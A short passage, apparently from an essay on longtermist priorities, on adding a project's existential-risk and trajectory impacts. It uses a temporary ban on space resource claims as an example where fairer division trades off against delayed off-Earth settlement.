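We can add a project's existential and trajectory impact instead of deciding which aim it belongs to, as with the treaty that improved both survival and quality. Decisions are harder when one number is positive and the other negative, as in Strong World Government. A temporary ban on claiming resources in space might be another example. It could allow a fairer division later, but if it also delayed the first self-sufficient settlement beyond Earth, humanity would remain vulnerable to disasters on Earth for longer.
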